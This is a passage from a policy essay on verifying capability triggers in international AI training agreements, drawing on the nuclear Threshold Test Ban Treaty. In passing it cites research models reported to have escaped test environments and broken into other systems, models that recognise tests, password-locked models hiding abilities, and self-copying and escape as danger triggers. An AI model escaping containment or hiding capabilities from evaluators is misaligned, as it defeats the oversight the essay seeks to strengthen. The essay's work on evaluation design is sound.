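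The parties could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents. Finke considers this weak evidence that larger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. The elicitation gap is another reason for caution, because a model's dangerous abilities cause no incidents until someone discovers them.

What happens when governments can't agree on the evidence may matter more than the exact condition. Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years unless the parties accept new conditions or extend it by two years. A government that wanted to resume training could dispute the tests, refuse an extension and wait for the limit to expire. The agreement from Scher and colleagues has no end date, and either the United States or China can block an increase in the cap. This is closer to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher,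 2025), which calls for a halt until there is "justified confidence" that progress can resume safely. But either country can also block a lasting reduction in the cap, so a deadlock keeps the cap where it is even after improved methods have made it too high.

Finke suggests that limits on capability might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would restrict only dangerous systems. Possible triggers include a model's ability to copy itself without help, carry out cyberattacks at a set level or do a large share of today's cognitive work. Finke regards such limits as an unsolved problem, partly because nobody has defined capability levels that developers couldn't game. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a threshold that includes models likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, but according to Scholefield and colleagues it admits that this would be hard to predict and enforce.

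None of the three proposals specifies how thoroughly testers must elicit a model's capabilities. The parties could postpone that decision under a compute cap until they had to judge an existing model or change the cap, but a capability trigger would require a standard before the first inspection.

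## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: a limit judged by a biased measurement

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is about the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Neither country could accurately measure whether the other was complying. American analysts had to infer Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded more than 2,000 kilometres away, and their formula overestimated the yields. For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union, probably wrongly, of likely violations.

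### The limit and who judged it

The negotiators left the treaty's yield limit blank for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to fill in at their summit, according to the former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, so van der Vink and Paine think the 150-kiloton limit was meant to protect the American weapons programme.

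The agreement, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), created no body to decide whether a test had broken the limit. Each side relied on its own monitoring, promised not to interfere with the other's, and agreed to answer questions. A separate understanding excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly.

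The original protocol also required each country to disclose the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. This delayed the exchange of yield data that might have reduced their doubts.

### From a seismic wave to a yield

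The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by a research agency of the US Congress, describes three steps:

1. Analysts calculate the explosion's seismic magnitude from P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth and usually arrive first. At each station, m = log10(A/P) + D, where A is the height of the largest early wave in nanometres, P is the length of one wave cycle in seconds and D corrects for distance. They average the results from many stations.
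2. They subtract a bias correction, c, for the difference between the rock at the test site and the rock where they calibrated the formula.
3. They convert the corrected magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons.

The last two steps use the relationship

m = a + b × log10(Y) + c, so Y = 10^((m − a − c)/b).

The United States worked out a and b from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, whose yields it knew. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the cold, old rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced P waves about twice as high in Kazakhstan as in Nevada, a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude.

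The American values of a and b were classified, but invented values show the effect. If a is 4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.35, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 5.74 in Nevada and 6.09 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who ignored c would estimate the Kazakh explosion at about 410 kilotons. With half the proper correction, the estimate would still be about 250 kilotons.

More stations would not have solved this problem, just as repeating an AI test doesn't close an elicitation gap. An error of this kind had already come to light in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT in Alaska and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

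In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction made illegal tests harder to miss, but it also made legal tests near the limit look like violations. Later panels repeatedly recommended larger corrections.

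### One estimate against the limit

Even a properly corrected estimate has a range around it, which seismologists express as an uncertainty factor. With a factor of 2, the true yield has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that officials often gave a factor of 2 for Soviet tests. It thought newer methods could reduce the factor to 1.5 or 1.6, and calibrating the Soviet site would lower it to 1.3, the same as in Nevada.

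For example, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used P waves to estimate the yield of a Soviet explosion on 27 December 1981 at 176 kilotons, after a bias correction of 0.35. The table shows how far that estimate was from proving a violation.

| Uncertainty factor | 95% range for an estimate of 176 kilotons | Estimate needed to show a violation | Estimate needed to rule one out |
|---|---|---|---|
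| 2 | 88 to 352 | Above 300 | Below 75 |
| 1.5 | 117 to 264 | Above 225 | Below 100 |
| 1.3 | 135 to 229 | Above 195 | Below 115 |

The limit of 150 lies inside all three ranges, so the estimate shows neither compliance nor a violation. At a factor of 2, the same is true of any estimate between 75 and 300. The burden of proof matters a great deal in that interval. The 95% level is a convention, and for a one-sided question, such as whether the yield was above the limit, it amounts to 97.5%.

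Including surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock, lowered the 1981 estimate to 161 kilotons. Combining methods also reduces random error. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√n).

Combining three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. But it doesn't reduce an error that all the measurements share, such as a wrong value for c.

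The same distinction determines whether a country could exploit the uncertainty. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had only about 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the country couldn't know beforehand which way the error would go. A smaller violation would be easier to hide once but hard to repeat. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty, a 200-kiloton test would measure 150 or less about one time in five, but if the errors are independent, five such tests would all do so only about once in 2,500 attempts. But a country that knew its rival's correction was too large could have exploited that error in every test.

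### The charges of "likely" violation

Successive US administrations disagreed about how much uncertainty was tolerable. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted an uncertainty of a factor of 2 because they expected to detect a sustained programme of illegal tests and thought a single one would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration considered the same uncertainty too large. It reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) made similar accusations from outside government.

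The accusers had two main seismic arguments. Several Soviet tests had much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and the biggest explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly larger about two years after the treaty was signed. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, answered that analysts had not properly accounted for the different geology. The increase also had other possible explanations. The Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, and testing in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern before the treaty.

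The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole record instead of single explosions. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, as did about the same number of American tests. If a country tests right at the limit, about half its estimates should come out slightly above it. All the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected from legal tests, and statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, also found a pattern consistent with the limit.

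This is strong evidence against large or frequent violations, but it can't show that every test complied. The result also depends on the correction of 0.35, which Sykes and his colleagues had chosen to make their P-wave estimates agree with their surface-wave estimates. That agreement was therefore not independent confirmation.

In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the government could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. He treated the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of cheating. A rule-out standard could justify precautions in the same circumstances, but not an accusation. In 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

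Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. They quote a former Pentagon official who described that strategy approvingly, which gives the claim some support. But both authors were critics of the policy, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study that disputed it.

### The joint experiment of 1988

The two governments eventually let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion on site. These tests, called the Joint Verification Experiment, took place in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan in September.

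The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers drilled a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast it shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts could calculate the yield from the cable's rate of shortening and the properties of the rock. The US government claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, no better than the factor expected from calibrated seismic stations. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the crushing point would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

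Better access didn't remove the uncertainty in the Nevada test. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. US officials said the yield was below the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet stations had measured 140. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 is consistent with a yield of 125 to 212 kilotons, so both governments could have been right.

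In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test from seismic waves, very close to the on-site results. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) obtained 118 kilotons from a different kind of wave, recorded at four stations within 750 kilometres. The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns one explosion. Sykes and Ekstrom gave an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68% level, which corresponds to roughly 1.6 at 95%, so their estimate alone would have been consistent with a yield as high as about 180 kilotons.

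A joint experiment can also correct the formula. Suppose the cable gives 115 kilotons and distant stations record a magnitude of 6.0. With the invented constants from before,

c = 6.0 − 4 − 0.8 × log10(115) = 0.35.

The cable measurement is uncertain by a factor of 1.3, which would leave c uncertain by about 0.09. Analysts could reduce this uncertainty with more explosions of known yield. Because the correction could then be applied to old tests as well as new ones, the Office of Technology Assessment saw some weight in the argument that the Soviets would hardly have offered to calibrate the site if they had been cheating there. A correction holds only where the geology is similar, so a site with varied geology needs several calibration explosions.

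Soviet records provided further evidence. For four explosions with published yields and suitable recordings from Norway, the seismic measurements fell within a factor of 1.3. *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (1992) reports that the American defence research agency DARPA later obtained Soviet yields for more than 40 tests at the Arctic site, which researchers could compare with earlier estimates.

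### On-site rights in the 1990 protocol

In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol, and the treaty entered into force that December. The protocol linked the right to verify a test to its planned yield:

- Above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors to collect data on the conditions of the test and check what the testing country had declared.
- Above 50 kilotons, it could measure the yield with cables near the explosion, use designated seismic stations, or do both. If it didn't use the cables, it could still carry out an on-site inspection.

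These levels are far below the limit, so inspectors didn't have to wait for a suspected violation. The testing country declared the planned yield, but understating it would have been risky. Even with an uncertainty factor of 2, a 160-kiloton explosion would measure below 80 kilotons only about once in 40 tests, so distant stations would probably expose a country that had declared 45 kilotons.

The protocol also dealt with tests that might be hard to measure. If the bomb's container or the layout of the hole was unusual, the other country could demand a reference test with a standard layout, measure it on site, and compare its seismic signals with those from the unusual test. If a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could still measure two of the largest tests that year with its cables.

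### An allowance inside the threshold

The treaty limited the true yield and left each government to decide how to treat measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, builds one kind of allowance into its threshold. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

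These figures allow for material that is unavoidably lost in processing and manufacture. If a quarter of the plutonium were lost (an invented rate), 8 kilograms would leave 6 for the bomb. An inspector doesn't have to estimate a country's losses or show that the country knows how to build a weapon, because the same figure applies to every country.

Inspectors handle errors in measuring the material separately from the allowance. The allowance raises the threshold, because a country needs more material than ends up in the bomb, whereas an elicitation margin built into a training trigger would lower it. Fixing such a number in advance prevents an argument over every case, but the number can still be wrong. Critics of the IAEA's figures have long argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with less plutonium.

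### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The comparison with elicitation is only an analogy, and the most obvious difference is the direction of the error. The Nevada formula made legal explosions look illegal, whereas under-elicitation makes a model that has reached a trigger look as if it falls short. A government wrongly accused of a violation could be expected to protest immediately, but a developer whose model was wrongly cleared would have no reason to complain.

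The seismic bias also had a physical cause that scientists could investigate without a nuclear test, for example by measuring heat flow and the speed of earthquake waves. The rock beneath Kazakhstan didn't change between explosions, so a correction from 1988 was also useful for a test from 1978. But a new AI model may respond differently than its predecessor to the same scaffold or token budget, as AISI found when newer models gained more from extra tokens on some tasks.

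Calibration also needs a known answer. For a nuclear test, the country that exploded the device could determine the yield to within about 10% by analysing the radioactive products. Researchers can use the password to find a password-locked model's true capability, but they have no equivalent for an ordinary model. The joint tests by national AI institutes compared methods only with each other, because they had no known true capability to check them against.

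Finally, an explosion's yield doesn't change after the explosion, so a better instrument in 1990 could correct only the estimate of a 1981 test's yield. A better scaffold, however, can make an existing model more capable without changing its weights. A joint experiment could therefore show how much testers miss with current methods, but it couldn't measure the effect of a technique that nobody has invented.

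## Whether to add a margin, and who must show that elicitation was thorough

Inspectors who can't check an AI test against a known answer still have to report a finding. The parties to an agreement therefore need a rule for handling the remaining doubt, and they have to decide who must reduce it. Published proposals mostly concern companies' own decisions and consider one rule at a time, so comparing the rules for a training trigger takes some inference.

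### Five ways to handle the gap

The main options are:

- Inspectors add a numerical margin to the measured score before they compare it with the trigger.
- The parties set a lower threshold in advance and compare the unadjusted score with that.
- Under a rule-out standard, training halts unless testing shows that the model is below the trigger.
- Inspectors limit the finding to a stated budget and an expiry date, such as "below the trigger with up to 20 million tokens per task, until 30 June".
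- The parties make retesting compulsory after a set time, a major upgrade or the discovery of a better technique.

| Design | Testing gap | Outsider gap | Developer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical margin | Covered, if someone has measured what better testing adds | Needs a separate estimate for attackers who hold the weights | Covered, if the margin grows with the time until the next test |
| Lower threshold | Covered by the same amount for every model | Partly covered | Partly covered, however long the wait until the next test |
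| Rule-out standard | Covered | Covered only if the question includes stolen weights | Covered only if the question includes later upgrades |
| Stated budget and expiry date | Disclosed but not covered | Not covered, since a thief can ignore both limits | Partly covered, because the finding lapses |
| Compulsory retesting | Covered late, once someone finds a better method | Detected, but too late to recall the weights | Covered, except between tests |

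Adding a fixed margin to every score gives the same findings as lowering the threshold by that amount. For example, adding 8 points and comparing the result with 50 is the same as comparing the unadjusted score with 42. The difference is political, because governments can agree on 42 before they know whose models will reach it, which makes it harder to claim later that someone chose the number to hurt a rival. But a threshold fixed in advance can't reflect how well a particular test went.

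A rule-out standard still needs a number, because someone has to decide how far below the trigger a result must be. Anthropic's 2024 policy left that decision to the company's own staff, an arrangement rival governments would not accept.

Limiting a finding is the most honest design, because inspectors then claim only what they tested. METR did something similar when it found that "further incremental development" of models like OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. It limited that finding by the kind of development, not by a date. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked whether the new model counted as incremental development and concluded that it did. A treaty could use both limits, so that a finding lapses on a set day or at the first major change to the model, whichever comes first.

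The designs work best together. Governments learn from a limited finding what the inspectors did, a margin allows for the capability they probably missed, and retesting corrects the margin if it was wrong. None of the designs does much about the theft of weights, which requires better security.

### Weak and late tests

Lower thresholds and retesting help only if the tests can detect a crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Each AI system has a true danger level, y, on a single scale, and the tests have a detection rate, r, which can differ between levels. Testers report the highest level that any test detected, so their estimate can be too low but never too high. With a constant detection rate and a threshold of y*, the chance that they have missed a crossing is

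P(missed) = e^(−r(y − y*)).

If r is 0.5 and the threshold is 5, testers have a 61% chance of missing a system at level 6 and a 22% chance of missing one at level 8. Poor tests may therefore miss a crossing until capability is well past the threshold.

Bova and colleagues give examples in which the danger level rises by 1 per time step up to 10, with the threshold at 5. Their results are consistent with detection rates of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. In the last two columns, the detection rate drops to 0.1 when the danger level is above 6, as might happen if nobody had funded harder tests.

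| Tests | Average delay | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay without harder tests | Chance of never detecting it without harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 steps | Almost zero | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% | 1.27 steps | About 40% |

The shorter delay for weak tests in the fourth column is misleading, because the averages leave out crossings that nobody ever detects.

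With a threshold of 4, the same formula gives about 25% instead of 40%, because more of the useful tests lie above the threshold. When Bova and colleagues raised the threshold past the point where the tests became poor, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80%. A treaty that sets its trigger beyond the reach of existing tests would have this problem from the start, and METR's suite already has too few tasks at the lengths that matter.

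In the model, competition could also weaken tests over time, because developers in a race cut the time and money they spend on new ones. The older tests keep working for a while, so the estimates look accurate until AI systems become too capable for those tests, and then the error grows quickly. Bova and colleagues add that staff facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false alarms and put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

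All the numbers in the model are invented, and Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates from real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. The model also has no false alarms, so it makes a lower threshold look better than it would be in practice, where some harmless AI systems would be halted. It can show which way a change in the tests or the threshold pushes the result, but negotiators can't use it to choose a threshold.

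### A margin in percentage points

METR's GPT-4 experiment gives the most obvious numbers for a margin. Suppose a treaty sets its trigger at 50% of tasks and a model scores 38±6%, as METR's best agent did. METR measured gains of 8 points from its own tools, prompts and reward model, and 26 points from OpenAI's post-training.

| Margin | Adjusted score | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 46% | Not reached |
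| 26 points | 64% | Reached |

Both margins come from the same experiment but measure different things. The 26 points are the improvement that post-training made to a raw model. A model at 38% has already had that training, so adding the 26 points would count the same improvement twice. That margin would suit an inspector who had tested a model before post-training and wanted to know how it would perform afterward.

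The 38% already includes the 8 points, so adding another 8 as a margin assumes that a further round of similar work would yield about the same gain. It might yield less, because the easy improvements have already been made, or more, because METR lacked access to the weights.

An 8-point margin also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. The gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and the score could be off by 6 points in either direction. If these errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the attainable score is 46%, plus or minus 10 points, which leaves a chance of about 22% that it is above 50%. Parties who wanted that chance to be at most 5% would need a margin of about 17 points, which would change the finding to "reached".

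The parties could therefore negotiate over the acceptable chance of a mistake and calculate the margin from it. At a 22% chance of a mistake, halting is the better choice if they think wrongly clearing a model would do more than about three and a half times as much harm as halting one needlessly (0.78/0.22). Governments would disagree about that ratio, but it is the right thing for them to argue about.

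### A margin in months

A margin in points doesn't depend on how long the developer has before the next test. METR's protocol calls for an adjustment for "n months of elicitation effort" but, as METR acknowledged, nobody had measured how the time horizon grows with effort. One way to fill the gap is to assume steady growth:

adjusted horizon = h × 2^(t/D),

where h is the measured time horizon, t is the period that the finding has to cover and D is the time in which horizons double.

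Suppose the trigger is a horizon of 40 hours and a model's measured horizon is 16 hours. Press accounts of METR's November results give a doubling time of about 3.6 months across leading models. The table compares that with a slower doubling time of 12 months.

| Period covered | Adjusted horizon if D is 3.6 months | Adjusted horizon if D is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29 hours | 19 hours |
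| 6 months | 51 hours | 23 hours |
| 12 months | 161 hours | 32 hours |

Turning the formula round gives an expiry date. The adjusted horizon reaches a trigger of T hours after

t = D × log2(T/h),

which is just under 5 months at the faster rate and about 16 months at the slower one. A "not reached" finding could simply lapse at that point unless inspectors had tested the model again.

The slower rate is probably closer to the truth for a single model. The 3.6-month trend compares each new model with earlier ones, so it includes gains from larger training runs, better data and better algorithms, but only post-training enhancements improve a model that already exists. Anthropic informally estimated that effective compute increased 35-fold a year from all sources, with post-training enhancements contributing a factor of 3, or about 31% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons follow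 effective compute, enhancements alone would double a model's horizon in about 12 months instead of 3.6.

This is a rough calculation from estimates that cover 2018 to 2024, and the share due to post-training may have changed since then. METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex beat METR's own scaffolds, which is consistent with a slow rate. But the rate may be unreliable for a single model, because improvements can come in jumps that a smooth formula will miss. Within weeks, for example, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the earlier version never had.

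If the finding also permits the developer to start a larger training run, the parties should use the faster trend. The margin then covers growth from training as well as elicitation, and they should label it that way.

The formula has other weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not add the same difficulty each time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The main irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, so it matters little for a 40-hour trigger unless longer tasks, for which there is less data, show a similar one.

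The starting value is uncertain too. METR estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom, a gap equal to about eight months of progress at the faster rate. An inspector who adjusted only the central estimate for future growth would miss an equally large uncertainty about the model's current capability.

Naam would object to the doubling time, since in OpenAI's data the horizon on its real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. That is a good reason not to use a benchmark trend for a trigger based on real work, but it doesn't affect a trigger measured in benchmark hours. The trend could also speed up. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae, and saw no evidence of a major obstacle to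 progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast. The parties should therefore update D at each retest.

### The case for a margin, and the objections

The best argument for adding a margin is that unadjusted scores are too low on average. Once inspectors have removed successes due to cheating or memorised answers, better elicitation can raise a score but can't show that the model is less capable than the score indicated. The error can also be large. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

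Adding no margin means assuming a margin of zero, the only figure that the experiments rule out as a general estimate. Critics can still object that any particular margin is arbitrary, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because it couldn't justify the number. The parties could therefore begin with a provisional margin and replace it with one based on evidence. METR's guidelines suggest comparing each forecast of a model's future performance with what the model later achieved. After 20 such comparisons, an inspectorate would know its usual error. This works only if the inspectorate keeps access to old models, and its past errors may not predict how much testers will miss in a new kind of model.

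Double counting is harder to avoid. Suppose negotiators believe that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60% but set the trigger at 50% to be safe. The model scores 38%, but inspectors use the top of the error range, 44%, and add an 8-point margin. This brings the total to 52%, so training halts. Yet the best estimate of the model's attainable score is 46%, which is 14 points below the level the negotiators considered dangerous. Each allowance looked reasonable, but together they made the rule much stricter than the negotiators intended.

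METR noticed a similar trade-off in its protocol. Evaluators can choose a high threshold and demand great confidence that a model is below it, or choose a low threshold and demand less confidence. The parties should list every allowance in one place, with the doubt it covers, and use each allowance only once.

A developer might also object that it has to stop because of an ability nobody has shown. This is the most serious objection, because with a margin, a model that failed most of its tests can still be found to have "reached" the trigger. The US accusations against the Soviet Union show the danger of treating a lack of proof as proof. The parties could avoid this mistake by allowing three findings. "Reached" would mean the model had demonstrated the capability. "Not ruled out" would mean only the adjusted score was above the trigger, and would halt training without accusing anyone of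 a breach. "Not reached" would mean even the adjusted score was below the trigger.

The three labels don't reduce the burden of a precautionary halt on the developer, so a "not ruled out" finding should lead quickly to better tests. The developer would benefit from delaying those tests if the halt ended automatically after 60 days, and a rival would benefit from delaying them if the halt had no deadline. One solution is a time limit that pauses while the developer is delaying the tests but keeps running while the inspectors are.

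Margins can also encourage developers to test less. If inspectors add 8 points to every score, a developer who works hard on elicitation only brings its own model closer to the trigger. The margin should therefore shrink as testing improves. Inspectors might add 20 points to a result that nobody has repeated, but only 8 if an independent team has tried to beat it and failed. A score of 32% from a casual test would then become 52% and lead to a halt, while a score of 38% from a thorough test would become 46% and would not.

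That incentive fails in the case that matters most. A developer who suspects that good elicitation would bring its model to 48% can submit a score of 25% from a very poor test. With the larger margin, the adjusted score is 45% and training continues, whereas thorough testing would have given an adjusted score of 56%. No schedule of margins can make a developer want to find a capability that would stop its own training, so somebody else has to look for it as well.

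### Who should carry the burden

The burden of proof has two elements, which can fall on different parties. One is doing the testing and producing the evidence, and the other is losing if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the testing of the model at 38% was clearly poor. With that same score, training continues if inspectors must prove that the model has reached the trigger, but stops if the developer must show that it hasn't.

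| Party | Access | Expertise | Who pays | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Greatest for its own model | The developer, which already has the staff and chips | To find too little |
| Host state | Can compel the developer by law | Varies widely | Its taxpayers | To protect its own industry |
| Inspectorate | Whatever the treaty grants | Has to recruit it | All parties | Few direct interests, but reluctant to offend its main funders |
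| Accusing state | Public products and intelligence | Possibly high | The accuser, if the rules say so | To allege hidden ability in a rival's model |

The developer should produce most of the evidence, because it holds most of it. According to Holz's *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz writes that outsiders had no means of discovering, reproducing or verifying this.

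Cost is a weaker reason to spare the developer. At METR's suggested limit of $2 million per evaluation, ten a year would cost $20 million, which is small beside the cost of a frontier training run. METR thought much more than this might start to be a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers. Delay may be a greater burden than the cost of testing, since a month's pause after each of several tests would take up much of a year unless developers test while they train.

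But a developer can't be trusted to judge its own evidence, because it can get a low score by putting little effort into elicitation. Proving that it did so on purpose would be very difficult, and the treaty should not require such proof.

The host state signs the treaty, so it should answer for the developer's cooperation. It can also order a company to open its records, which an inspectorate usually can't. But it is a poor judge of whether elicitation was thorough, because it may care more about keeping its leading developer ahead than about finding a capability, and it can invoke national security to withhold evidence.

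An accusing state has the opposite motive. A claim that a rival's model has a hidden ability is very hard to refute, because if a test doesn't find the ability, the accuser can always say that the inspectors didn't look hard enough. If an accusation alone shifted the burden of proof to the developer, a government could delay every competing model with almost no effort. An accuser should have to name a task, a technique or some other specific reason for doubt. Its specialists may know techniques that the inspectors don't, so the treaty should give it a way to use those techniques.

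That leaves the inspectorate to decide, which it can do only with good access. The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* explains that if evaluators have a version without safety training and can fine-tune it, their failure to find a dangerous ability is better evidence that ordinary users won't find it either. To judge the risk from stolen weights, evaluators need everything that a thief would have. Apollo Research (2026) adds that a model's behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises tests, so evaluators need to examine its internals too.

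Evaluators today seldom have that position. Those interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a lopsided relationship with the companies and possible conflicts of interest. Access also proves little unless evaluators use it well, which is the claim in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

On balance, the developer should produce the evidence, its host state should guarantee access, and the inspectorate should repeat the most important tests and decide. Any remaining doubt should count against continued training, because the developer controls most of the means of removing it. This is a judgment about incentives, and no existing body applies it as a rule.

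### Why nobody can prove that elicitation was complete

A developer might accept the burden of proof and still be unable to meet it if that means proving that no better elicitation method exists. Such a proof would have to cover every prompt, tool, scaffold and training method that anyone could devise, and testers can try only some of them.

Statistics help a little in estimating what testers missed. Suppose testers try 100 different techniques and none raises the score by more than 8 points. If those techniques were a random sample, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of similar techniques would do better (1 − 0.05^(1/100)). But if the true share were 3% and other people tried 50 more techniques, there would still be a 78% chance that at least one would raise the score by more than 8 points (1 − 0.97^50). The calculation also doesn't cover new kinds of technique, because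 the sample didn't include any.

Barnett and Thiergart also mention that models can learn while they work. A model with most of the skills that a dangerous task requires might fail the test and later pick up the missing skill from material it reads during the task. Testers who examined each skill separately would have trouble predicting that.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators deal with such doubts openly. Developers would publish a list of the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, and independent experts would review the justifications. For an existing model there are three main assumptions:

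- The evaluators have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are good substitutes, so that a model which fails them can't do the dangerous task by another route.
- The evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

Forecasts about future models need several more assumptions. For instance, warning signs must appear far enough ahead of a dangerous ability for evaluators to catch them, and evaluators must track everything that makes models more capable, including data, algorithms and computation. Barnett and Thiergart want development to halt if testing shows unacceptable danger, if the developer does not list its assumptions, or if experts find its justifications for them inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions should be very likely to hold in the experts' judgment.

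This would put the burden of doubt on the developer and show which assumption was in dispute. But the standard may be impossible to meet for the triggers that matter most. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers could justify their elicitation for misuse by people if evaluators had much better access to the model than the public has. For risks from a model acting on its own, evaluators would need to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and it is "currently unclear" how anyone could justify claiming that they had.

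Read strictly, the proposal would therefore halt every model that might be dangerous on its own, whatever its score. That would be consistent with aiming for a general halt, but the parties could then use a compute cap instead of a capability trigger. Governments that want the trigger to apply to some models and not others have to accept something less than proof.

### A duty that a developer could meet

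METR's guidelines come closer to a usable standard, because evaluators declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. The duty below combines that declaration with parts of other published proposals, and no existing rule contains all of it.

1. **Declared assumptions.** Before testing starts, the developer states whose abilities the test should match, which post-training it expects to add and how long the finding must last. It also lists the doubts that the margin covers. Inspectors can then dispute an assumption before anyone knows the score.
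2. **Stated effort.** The developer reports its budget, staff time and the techniques that it tried, including those that failed. AISI's elicitation protocol, a checklist of good practice, could be the basis for the form. METR's protocol suggests a minimum budget of twice what human labour would cost, so a 40-hour task at $100 an hour would need $8,000 of computation per attempt. METR chose that figure in 2024, when agents rarely made good use of more. AISI's later hacking results are a reason to test larger budgets too.
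3. **Replication.** A team that doesn't depend on the developer tries to beat the score. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that no developer own or govern the evaluators, and that no payment depend on what they find. They also want developers to admit several organisations and to let them publish their disagreements. A disagreement about a capability finding would itself be evidence that the margin should be larger.
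4. **Challenge tests.** Any party may propose a specific technique or task, and the inspectorate runs it. To prevent abuse, each government could have a few challenges a year and pay for those that change nothing. Inspectors should face a challenge as well. METR suggests using a password-locked model to check whether an evaluation procedure finds the hidden ability.

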